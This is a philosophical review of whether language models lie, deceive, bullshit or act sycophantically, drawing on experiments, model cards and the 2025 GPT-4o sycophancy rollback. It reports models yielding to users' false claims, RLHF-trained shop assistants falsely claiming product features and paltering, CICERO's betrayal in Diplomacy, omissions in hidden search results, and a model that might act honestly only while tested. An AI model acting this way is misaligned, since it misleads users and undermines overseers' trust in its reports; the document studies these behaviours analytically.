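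The example's numbers favor the user. Many people wrongly think that Sydney is the capital, so the user's saying so is probably weaker evidence than four to one. For a model that answers "Canberra" however you ask, the right starting credence might also be nearer 0.999, and the same testimony would lower it only to about 0.996. If the model in the Canberra case changed its belief, it gave the user's word far too much weight.

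Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophantic agreement is usually in-context updating, their term for a model revising its answers in light of information in the conversation. They consider this updating useful in general, but say it goes too far when a model agrees with a user's false claim. They use Bayes' rule only to judge whether a change of answer is warranted, and don't claim that models follow it.

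Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to four recent models: Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. If models agreed mainly to please the user, the user's claims should have had the most effect. When the researchers stated how often a source had been right in the past, the models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. The user did have some special influence, since an unsupported claim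 was more effective coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in another that only an independent grader would see it. People who agree with their boss to please him will often say something different when he can't hear them. The models followed the user's false claim about equally often in both conditions. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it when it mattered.

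This counts against the idea that the models knew better and were seeking the user's approval, but it doesn't show that they had come to believe the user. Training may have given them a habit of going along with users that persists even when there is nothing to gain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says. But neither a mistaken change of belief nor a habit is much like lying to please someone.

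Their results also show a drawback of making models less sycophantic. In a further test, the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and the suggested answers to those were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was less sycophantic partly because it was less likely to change its answer at all. The same caution applies to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which claims that the model gave up a correct answer for a user's wrong one in only 0.04% of cases on an internal test, since a model that never changed its answers would score even better.

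To see whether the two tendencies have a common cause, Shapira and colleagues took two smaller models, found the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic agreement, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tasks such as reading and programming. But they also became less likely to accept answers from credible sources, even when those answers would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of models following credible sources, about a third of the parameters were the same, compared with 70% to 85% between two searches for sycophancy that used different examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on partly the same parameters.

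This is compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' findings. Like the junior doctor, a model can retain information that a claim is false but give more weight to the person who made it. The two studies also agree about praise, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that agreeing with false claims shares a mechanism with giving overly positive feedback on a user's work. Updating would be a strange explanation of the business-plan case anyway, since asking for an opinion on a plan is hardly evidence that the plan is good.

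In the Canberra case, it is at least as plausible that the model updated its belief as that it lied. One could test this by telling the model that the user would never see its next answer and asking for the capital again. An answer of "Canberra" would suggest that the model had kept its belief and was trying to please the user, while "Sydney" would suggest that it had taken the user's word or fallen into a habit of agreeing.

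### What developers mean by "deception"

Developers publish reports on their models, called model cards or system cards, which often include results for "deception". xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies, which it describes as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". This is very close to the traditional definition of lying. xAI measured the rate with MASK, a test of how often a model under pressure contradicts its answers to neutral prompts. The test uses the neutral answers as evidence of what the model knows and takes the intention from the scenario, although a reader of the definition could easily conclude that xAI had checked both. Nobody in the test ends up with a false belief, so nobody has been deceived in the ordinary sense.

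Such figures can still matter in decisions about releasing a model. xAI's safety framework set a limit of 50% on the dishonesty rate. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, the company announced the week after publishing the framework that it had released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. This reply would be reasonable if false press statements were the only danger, but a programmer has more to fear from a model that says its code works when it doesn't, and a MASK score is poor evidence of whether a model does this.

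Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections on MASK, misleading users, inventing facts, passing on flawed results uncritically, and overconfidence. The company found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model may think such an answer is probably right, in which case it isn't lying about the subject, but it still gives the user a false impression of how reliable the answer is.

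Some of what developers call deception involves no false statement. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blogger's notes on an Anthropic report, describes a test in which the model could use a search tool whose results the user wouldn't see. The testers planted fake results, and in some cases the model left out what it had found about Anthropic. The blogger calls this "lying by omission", although omissions aren't lies on the traditional definition and MASK excludes them by design. Yet Anthropic introduced the case as the most concerning example of deception-related behaviour it had seen during the model's training.

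## Can there be deception or bullshit without a mind?

A male *Photinus* firefly flashes in flight to find a mate, and lands near a female who answers in the pattern of his species. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, can give the same answer, and they eat him when he lands. Biologists call this deception without assuming that the *Photuris* female thinks about what the male believes. She flashes this way because females who did so in the past ate more and left more offspring.

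This is functional deception, and the misleading flash's function is to get the female a meal. If chatbots can deceive in this way, a user could complain of deception without showing that the model believes or intends anything. Other critics call a chatbot's replies bullshit, which also doesn't require the speaker to believe what it says is false.

### Signals that pay

Zachary Kenton and colleagues adapted a biological definition of deception to AI in 2021. According to Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), a signaller deceives a receiver under this definition when the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was true, but it isn't true. For example, a male firefly may land in response to a flash, which would be appropriate if the flash came from a *Photinus* female, when it actually came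 from something else that benefits from his landing.

It's harder to say what benefits a chatbot. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots have no interests, nothing benefits them. Kenton and colleagues suggest counting as a benefit anything that serves the model's training objective, or the goals we can infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney thinks that the training objective is too narrow a standard, and that inferring a model's goals is nearly as hard as finding out what it wants.

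Two more cases, alongside the Canberra case, help compare definitions. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* describes a model that has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. The model represents the claim as true, tells a user so and links to a forum post as evidence. This is an honest error, or as close to one as a model can come. In the second case, a hypothetical estate agent prints twenty sketch maps of a new housing development, each with small drawing errors, and keeps reprinting whichever one sells the most houses. The winning map puts the station much nearer than it is. The agent never notices, so nobody intended to mislead the buyers, but the error survived because it misled them.

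Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. By their definition, a system can deceive without literal beliefs or goals, as long as the false beliefs it causes belong to a regular pattern that is well explained by some outcome the system was optimised for. One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there.

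The estate agent's map fits this definition fairly well if we treat the map and the agent's way of choosing it as one system. A map with a chance misprint doesn't fit. The emoji case shouldn't either, since nothing the model was trained for depended on users believing in the emoji. But Park and colleagues also discuss models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, and they list imitating text among the outcomes a deceptive system might pursue. A model can imitate text even if nobody believes it, so in these cases the false belief is a by-product of imitation rather than a means to it.

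In the Canberra case, agreement might have earned high ratings during training only because some raters were mistaken. A rater who knew the capital would presumably have marked "Sydney" down. If so, the model tends to agree because agreement is rewarded as long as people stay mistaken, which makes it quite like the firefly. Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception. But if the model gave the user's testimony too much weight, as Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest models often do, the false belief wasn't a means to anything. You can't tell from one conversation which explanation is right, because the definition concerns a pattern and what explains it.

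### A functional definition that mentions belief

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, offer a more formal definition. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and takes an action. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or might benefit the signaller, the action is a rational response to the belief, and the belief conflicts with what the signaller believes.

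Chen and colleagues present this as a functional definition, based on studies of animal signalling, that makes no assumptions about intention. But the last condition refers to the signaller's belief. Read literally, it excludes the *Photuris* female unless she believes that she isn't a potential mate, and it excludes the map altogether. We also can't say whether the reply about Sydney was deceptive without knowing whether the model still believed the capital was Canberra, which is the question a functional definition was supposed to avoid. The condition also doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. The prisoner in Sartre's story, who accidentally sent his interrogators to the right place, would count as having deceived them if he gained by it.

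Elsewhere Chen and colleagues summarise their view without this condition, and ask only whether signals systematically cause false beliefs, change what the receiver does and benefit the sender. This summary fits the firefly much better. Alongside it, they give three useful signs that a false signal is deception rather than mere error: it becomes more likely when it is more useful to the sender, it keeps recurring in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do.

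Researchers can look for these signs without deciding whether a model has a mind. The models in Taylor and Bergen's games showed the first of them, because their false messages generally became more common when lying benefited the model. By contrast, sycophantic agreement in Shapira and colleagues' experiments hardly depended on whether the user would see the answer, which suggests a habit that isn't closely adjusted to when it is useful. It could still be functional deception, since a firefly might also flash when there is no male to catch.

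### What the user would think on reflection

Tarsney leaves out the sender's benefit as well. On his definition, a statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". In such conditions, she has all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think about it.

Suppose the user in the Canberra case is 40% sure that Sydney is the capital after reading the model's first answer, and would be only 1% sure after checking atlases and the Australian parliament's website. If the model then agrees that it is Sydney and the user becomes 90% sure, the reply has moved the user from 39 to 89 percentage points away from what they would believe after checking. The reply was therefore deceptive if it tends to have that effect.

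True statements can also be deceptive. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that a medicine will give her headaches, when careful reading would lead her to say 15%. If a model lists real cases of headaches until she puts the chance at 60%, her estimate has moved in the right direction, but it is now off by 45 points instead of 5.

Tarsney uses people's own considered beliefs as the standard because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what everyone ought to believe. If deceiving people only meant leading them away from justified beliefs, a chatbot could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to convince them, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe, and this wouldn't count as deception. His standard also suits the business plan, because we don't have to establish whether the plan is weak. We can ask what the person who wrote it would think of it after a few weeks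 of reading about similar businesses. In principle, researchers could test this by giving people the information and the time, though Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model properly would take thousands of hours.

The emoji reply is deceptive on this definition, and so is a map with an ordinary misprint, if we extend the definition from words to maps. The definition has an odder result for a stubborn user who would still insist that Sydney is Australia's capital after reading every atlas. A model would deceive him by convincing him of the truth, but not by agreeing with him.

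Tarsney's aim makes these results easier to accept. He proposes a stricter standard for AI output than we apply to people, because chatbots can mislead so many people at once. A reply that fails his test is bad whatever produced it, just as a car can fail a safety test without malice. But a user who says "it deceived me" usually means more than that the reply left them worse informed.

### When deception looks like honesty

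Thormann uses a human example to show what Tarsney's definition leaves out. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John that it's Tuesday. He laughs at her, and to stop him belittling her she shows him the phone, which convinces him. She has moved John away from what he would have believed with better information, and this served her purposes, but she was mistaken and did not deceive him. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements rather than deception in general, but argues that such definitions can't easily be extended to cover what he calls strategic deception.

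He also objects that skilled deception can look just like honesty. Suppose one model is honest, and another gives the same honest answers during safety tests because it represents that it is being tested. Their answers so far don't distinguish them. This is a problem of detection, and a definition can be correct even when nobody can tell whether something meets it. But the problem still matters for choosing a definition, because one that mentions only outputs and their effects gives researchers no guidance about what to look for inside the model.

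Thormann's remedy develops Chalmers's suggestion of "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Two states of a system count as a generalised belief that *p* and a generalised desire for *q* if together they function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* when *p* is true. The system must also be able to combine them flexibly, so that a different belief or desire would lead to different behaviour. A thermostat barely qualifies. Its reading of 15 degrees and its target of 20 together turn on the heating, and changing either number can change what the thermostat does. A table doesn't qualify, and neither does an animal's warning call that always has the same cause and effect.

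On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes or preserves their false belief in a claim, has a generalised belief that the claim is false, and behaves as it does because it has a generalised desire for them to believe the claim and a generalised belief that its behaviour will achieve this. Thermostats can't do this because they have no states that track what anyone believes. An opossum that plays dead by reflex and the map don't do it either. The model in the emoji case represents its claim as true, so it isn't deceiving anyone.

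The Canberra case probably fails this test too, even if the model still had the right answer. A model that agrees because contradicting users earned low ratings need not be trying to influence what the user believes. If it tailored its arguments to what this particular user was likely to find convincing, that would be better evidence of strategic deception. The praise for the business plan could be even less deceptive. Thormann points out that a model trained to satisfy users might do well with the false belief that all their ideas are genius, in which case its praise would express what it "believed".

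These attitudes are less controversial than real beliefs and desires, but researchers still need evidence that models have them. Thormann cites an experiment by Wannan Yang and colleagues in which models told to lie represented true statements in their last layers much as they would otherwise represent false ones. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity recorded under instructions to be honest, the models answered honestly. He thinks this and similar evidence is suggestive but not yet sufficient. The missing experiment would test whether the model represents the *user* as acquiring a false belief when it completes a deceptive answer, and whether disrupting that representation makes the model worse at deceiving.

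Which definition to use depends partly on its purpose. Tarsney's could be enough for a hospital deciding whether patients should consult a chatbot, because the hospital mainly needs to know whether patients end up misinformed. An engineer needs to know why the false answers occur. Correcting the training data might fix the emoji error, but it would not fix a model that agrees with users because agreement was rewarded.

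### Bullshit and hallucination

The travel agent who lies about Sydney has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it. Imagine a colleague of hers who has no idea what Australia's capital is but wants to sound well travelled, and says "Sydney, obviously." He isn't lying, because he doesn't believe the answer is wrong. But it isn't quite an honest mistake either, since he would have said whatever sounded impressive.

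Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. In a passage from *On Bullshit* quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that a bullshitter misrepresents his "enterprise", though he may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts or about what he takes the facts to be. The colleague presents himself as informing the client when he is trying to impress her. Bullshit therefore doesn't have to be false, and he would still have been bullshitting if he had happened to say "Canberra".

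In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to ChatGPT. Wyatt explains their distinction between hard and soft bullshit in *Output first*, a set of slides from a talk. All bullshit involves indifference to the truth of what one says. Hard bullshit, unlike soft bullshit, also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as in the passage from Frankfurt.

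Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true. If it has some, those intentions come from its designers, who built it to produce convincing text, which is often true but doesn't have to be. A rock doesn't intend to say what is true either, but they distinguish it from ChatGPT because ChatGPT produces text that looks like an attempt to say something true.

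They are less confident that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They argue that its function is to imitate human speech, and so to seem like someone with beliefs and purposes. If having that function counts as having an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is doing.

They reject "lie" because they don't think ChatGPT meets the traditional definition. They have three objections to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehoods. Someone who hallucinates seems to perceive a thing that isn't there, but ChatGPT doesn't perceive anything. People also usually hallucinate when something has gone wrong, whereas a language model produces an invented court case and a real one by the same process. Finally, the word suggests the wrong fix. If the problem were faulty perception, connecting the model to a reliable database should fix it, but they thought that attempts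 to do so had largely failed.

The point about databases is weaker now that newer models are much more reliable on factual questions. The objection about perception is partly a dispute over wording. OpenAI researchers quoted by Wyatt define a hallucination as a confidently generated answer that isn't true, which doesn't imply that the model perceives anything. The point about the process is stronger. A user who hears that a model occasionally hallucinates may conclude that its other answers came from a more dependable process.

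### Good answers and bad ones

If indifference to truth makes a reply bullshit, then the model's first answer, "Canberra", was bullshit too. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object to this consequence. Wyatt illustrates their objection with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth and gets five that don't exist. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft of his, and it identifies serious flaws he had missed. People would naturally call the list bullshit but not the review, yet both are bullshit on Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account.

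They could accept this. A student who bluffs through a seminar is still bluffing if she happens to be right. But if she were right nearly every time, on questions she couldn't have prepared for, we would doubt that she was bluffing. Gunkel and Coghlan similarly argue that when developers tune a model for correctness, it appears to track the truth, so it's misleading to call it wholly indifferent to truth.

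They also object that the account treats chatbots too much like people. We blame a human bullshitter because he could care about the truth and doesn't. Whether a chatbot could care is highly contentious. If it can't, it is "indifferent" to truth only as a calculator is indifferent to music, and calling it indifferent describes what kind of thing it is without criticizing it. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a Times Higher Education opinion piece whose author later wrote a rebuttal, likewise stresses that Frankfurt's project was a moral one.

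Gunkel and Coghlan would rather judge each output by its flaws, such as falsity, exaggeration, faulty logic and pseudo-profundity. Wyatt develops this into a definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova, a waiter in Nice tells a tourist that a dish is the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and it turns out to be sardines in oil. The description isn't exactly false, and an experienced diner might decode it, but it doesn't help the tourist decide what to order.

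This definition separates the invented articles from the useful review, but it doesn't separate bullshit from honest failure. A passer-by who sincerely sends you the wrong way hasn't furthered your inquiry either, yet you would hardly accuse her of bullshitting. Tarsney's definition of deception has the same weakness. A definition that considers only the output and its effect on people treats a careful mistake and a careless bluff alike whenever they do equal harm.

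Other replies keep Frankfurt's interest in how a speaker arrives at a claim, but doubt that every chatbot bullshits. Sarah Fisher argued in 2024 that language models can bullshit, in the sense that they may answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that they needn't if developers build in suitable safeguards. Whether a model bullshits would then depend on how it is made, just as whether a person does depends on character. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program and when it might not be. In the Canberra case, the accusation seems fairer after the second answer than after the first, because the model dropped a correct answer for no reason, as a speaker who puts agreement ahead of truth would.

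### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure a model's indifference to truth. They compare what a model claims with its "internal belief", which they estimate by giving it a multiple-choice question about the same claim and reading off the probability it assigns to the answer. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. If the model says "yes" whenever it gives a high probability and "no" whenever it gives a low one, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If its claims have nothing to do with its probabilities, the index is close to 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have an index near 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs, and Liang and colleagues interpret that as lying.

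The study used a simulated shop in which an assistant helps customers choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has private information about the products' features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the assistant saw the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or not listed. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

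In Llama 3 8B, the version for which they give full figures, the training greatly increased false or unsupported claims that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Judging by its multiple-choice answers, the model could still identify the truth about the products almost as well as before, but it had become less likely to report it. Meanwhile, more than 80% of its replies now received the top satisfaction rating.

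When the feature isn't listed, the assistant resembles Carson's Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about, which is a good example of bullshit. When the information shows that the feature is absent, a claim that it is present looks more like a lie, if the model has beliefs at all. The index doesn't separate the two, because real liars don't say the opposite of everything they believe. A salesman might have ten phones and know which five support 5G. He truthfully says that those five do, falsely says the same of four others, and admits the truth about the last. His claims have a correlation of 1/3 with his beliefs, which gives him an index of about 0.67, although he lied four times. A high index therefore shows that something other than the truth is influencing what a model says, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense.

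Liang and colleagues also found that, after the training, the assistant in the shop used more misleading language, including empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, increased most, by 57.8%, and the associated loss to customers nearly doubled. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were only about 8% to 10%. The shop seems to have encouraged misleading language particularly strongly, since a pleasing falsehood about the cheapest product was the surest way to satisfy the customer.

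These counts are less certain than the figures on false claims, because another language model did the counting and people who judged the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 80% of them agreed, the model's classification always matched theirs.

### Does training for accuracy make a model care about truth?

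Hicks, Humphries and Slater base their argument on what language models are designed to do, but in the shop experiment, training also affected how closely a model's claims followed the truth. When Liang and colleagues rewarded satisfaction, a measure of how closely the claims followed the product information fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that rewarding accuracy should be able to raise it, though they didn't test that.

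A model with a stronger connection to the truth doesn't necessarily care about it, just as Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer tracks the temperature without caring about anything. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater can't easily rely on this reply. In arguing for hard bullshit, they suggest that ChatGPT's function of imitating people might count as an intention to seem like a person. If a function can amount to an intention, a model trained to answer correctly has something like an intention to answer correctly. If it can't, their case for hard bullshit fails. Either way, soft bullshit is a fair charge only against models whose training gives accuracy little weight, unless it applies to everything that can't care.

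How developers reward accuracy also matters. The OpenAI researchers whom Wyatt quotes argue that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so training will teach it to guess confidently. It will be right more often, but it will also have learned to bluff like the travel agent's colleague. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" becomes the better reply. Only the second scheme rewards anything like a concern for truth, because someone who cares whether a claim is true tries not to make it when she can't tell.

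Even then, a model might have learned to satisfy whoever marks its answers. A student who cares about marks and a student who cares about chemistry will give the same exam answers unless the answer key contains a mistake. The Canberra case is a little like an exam with a mistaken examiner. If the model's developers rewarded both accuracy and approval, it might have had something like a concern for truth that gave way under pressure. Its second answer would then be closer to bullshit than its first. That difference disappears if everything a chatbot produces is bullshit.

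## Is "sycophancy" the right word for trained agreement and praise?

Unlike a bullshitter, who doesn't care about the truth, a sycophant wants someone's approval. Researchers usually call a model's reply sycophantic when it gives in to an insistent user. Few of them claim that the model wants anything, so some critics would replace the word.

The word "sycophant" comes from the Greek *sykophantēs*, which in ancient Athens meant someone who brought malicious or false accusations for his own profit. The Greek word combines "fig" and "show", and the usual explanation is that such people informed on those who exported figs illegally. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) trace the word through Latin and French, where it came to mean roughly a hypocrite or deceiver, to modern English, where it means a person who flatters the powerful to gain something.

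Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, report that early writers on AI safety often kept the motive, treating sycophancy as strategic or deceptive. Later researchers mostly set it aside. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models descriptions of users, such as a 38-year-old PhD candidate at MIT, and checked whether the answers shifted to suit them. Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked "Are you sure?" after correct answers to see whether models would abandon them. They also studied whether models tailored feedback to what users would like to hear. According to Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, researchers doing this kind of work call a model sycophantic if it adapts its output to please users, even when the result is wrong. The phrase "to please" still suggests a motive, but the tests recorded only the models' outputs.

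### How ratings reward agreement

If raters prefer agreement and praise, RLHF pushes a model towards them, and an example shows how strong that push can be. Suppose raters compare two replies to the weak business plan, one candid and one that calls it brilliant. They choose the praise 60% of the time, perhaps because some of them can't judge the plan and praise is pleasanter to read. The reward model then learns a score, *r*, for each reply. In the usual method, developers fit the scores so that

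probability that a rater prefers praise = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(praise) − *r*(candid)))

A preference of 60% corresponds to a gap between the scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best compromise between a high score and a small change is

new odds of praise = old odds of praise × e^(gap/β)

If the model praised weak plans 10% of the time before this training, its odds of praise were one to nine. With a weak penalty of β = 0.1, the training multiplies those odds by about 58, so the model praises weak plans about 86% of the time. With β = 1, it would praise them only about 14% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the best compromise, but they show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

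The calculation is the same whether the model ends up with something like a desire for approval or only a habit of praising. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar training on preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. They could agree on this even if they disagreed about what, if anything, the model wants.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too flattering. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot had uncritically praised virtually any idea. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

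OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse.

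Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

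This account explains the behaviour without referring to the model's opinions or aims. Yet OpenAI had called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement on the withdrawal, as quoted by Ye and colleagues. "Disingenuous" means insincere, and nothing in the company's explanation shows that the model privately thought less of people's ideas than it said.

### Are models complacent instead?

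Germani and Spitale argue that only people can be sycophants. They say the Athenian accuser, the French hypocrite and the English flatterer all acted for a purpose, whereas language models have no interests, social aims or idea of advantage. They would call a model "complacent", meaning that it tends not to question what users tell it, because its training and design favoured agreement over correction. Developers and executives can still be sycophants, and may use a complacent model to keep customers comfortable.

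The word's history supports this argument less than it seems to. Until recently only people could hold a conversation, so every sycophant was a person. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and now it means a machine. "Sycophant" once meant an informer and now means a flatterer, so its meaning could change again. The argument therefore depends on the claim that models have no aims. Butlin and Viebahn would agree that chatbots have no interests, but someone who attributes desires whenever doing so predicts behaviour well might not accept the claim.

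"Complacent" also describes a state of mind. A complacent night watchman doesn't check the doors because he is satisfied that all is well, and we blame him because he could have been more careful. If a model can't want approval, it presumably can't be satisfied either. Germani and Spitale could correctly reply that complacency requires no plan, but it is still an attitude, and they wanted a word for what a system demonstrably does.

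"Complacent" also fits some of the behaviour badly. A complacent colleague might let the claim about Sydney pass, or say that the business plan looks fine. She wouldn't call the plan brilliant without being asked, and she certainly wouldn't urge its author to resign tomorrow and get started. The GPT-4o update did give that kind of unprompted praise and encouragement. A closer word might be "complaisant", which means eager to oblige and comes from the French word that Germani and Spitale mention in their history of "complacent". But eagerness to oblige is a motive, so "complaisant" would bring back the problem they were trying to avoid.

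Their practical worry is that people who talk about sycophantic models will start to treat them as characters with bad manners, and try to teach them not to flatter instead of changing what training rewards. OpenAI's response is a small test of this, because the company called the model sycophantic throughout and still traced the problem to its reward signals and launch checks. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did propose hidden instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, which is similar to telling it not to flatter people. But in the same sentence OpenAI also promised to change its core training techniques. Fortune (2025) reported a similar view from outside the company, that a full cure would require substantial changes to how developers train models. So the word didn't stop people from looking for the cause in training, though it might mislead those who know less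 about how training works.

Germani and Spitale also say that complacency is easier to measure, for instance by counting how often a model accepts a false premise or corrects a mistake unasked. But researchers already count such things in studies of sycophancy. Defining the behaviour clearly is what makes it easier to measure, and researchers could do that under either name.

### Words that assume less

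Germani and Spitale cite Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) in support, but Ibrahim and Cheng want a milder reform. They accept that human terms are useful and probably unavoidable, but think researchers rely on them too much and miss other ways of thinking about models.

To measure how common such language is, they used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about an AI system better than "it". Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of computer science abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 34% to 40%. Among abstracts about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The method detects a way of writing, so it doesn't measure how many researchers believe models have minds.

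Ibrahim and Cheng criticise the word "sycophancy" partly because it contains a value judgement. On their account, a reply is sycophantic when it follows the user's prompt too closely to serve the user's goal. A one-sided reply may be useful to someone preparing for a debate who wants the strongest case for her own side, but the same reply would be sycophantic if she were trying to find out whether she was right. They also think the word could narrow the search for solutions, for example by encouraging developers to write prompts about independence or self-assertion, as if the model were too timid to disagree.

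Any useful term for the problem will contain some value judgement, because people want models to agree with users who are right. "Agrees with the user" is neutral, but it also covers replies that nobody wants to fix. So this part of the criticism is a better reason to say what the user needed than to drop the word "sycophancy".

Batzner and colleagues object on different grounds. They reviewed studies that measure sycophancy and found five methods: describing the user, asking "Are you sure?", inserting misleading keywords, pairing a picture with a misleading description, and having another language model judge the replies. None of the studies measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. One used human judges, but only to rate the model's overall performance. Since sycophancy is meant to win human approval, Batzner and colleagues think researchers who haven't measured human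 perception should use a term such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

Their recommendation would at least keep readers from mistaking a test of whether models change their answers for a test of whether users feel flattered. Rehani and colleagues later did ask people, in a questionnaire, how a chatbot comes across. But it isn't clear why perception should decide whether something is sycophancy. Flattery works best when its target takes it for honest praise, so asking the targets would miss the most successful cases. An observer who can see the weak plan alongside the praise can judge better, as can a researcher who knows the right answer. "Agreeableness" is also a human personality trait, and the word describes agreement better than it describes praise.

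### What experts call sycophantic

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour those papers studied by whether it concerned the user's claims and opinions or the user as a person, and by whether the model expressed it openly or more subtly, through tone, framing or omission. Forty-four papers studied open agreement with false claims, 12 studied open praise of the user's abilities or work, and only one studied subtler ways of deferring to the user's abilities.

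They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Some items described the opposite of sycophancy, such as correcting a user's error, and the researchers reversed their scores before calculating the averages below.

| What the behaviour concerns | Open | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| The user's claims and opinions | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| The user as a person | 1.15 | 0.14 |

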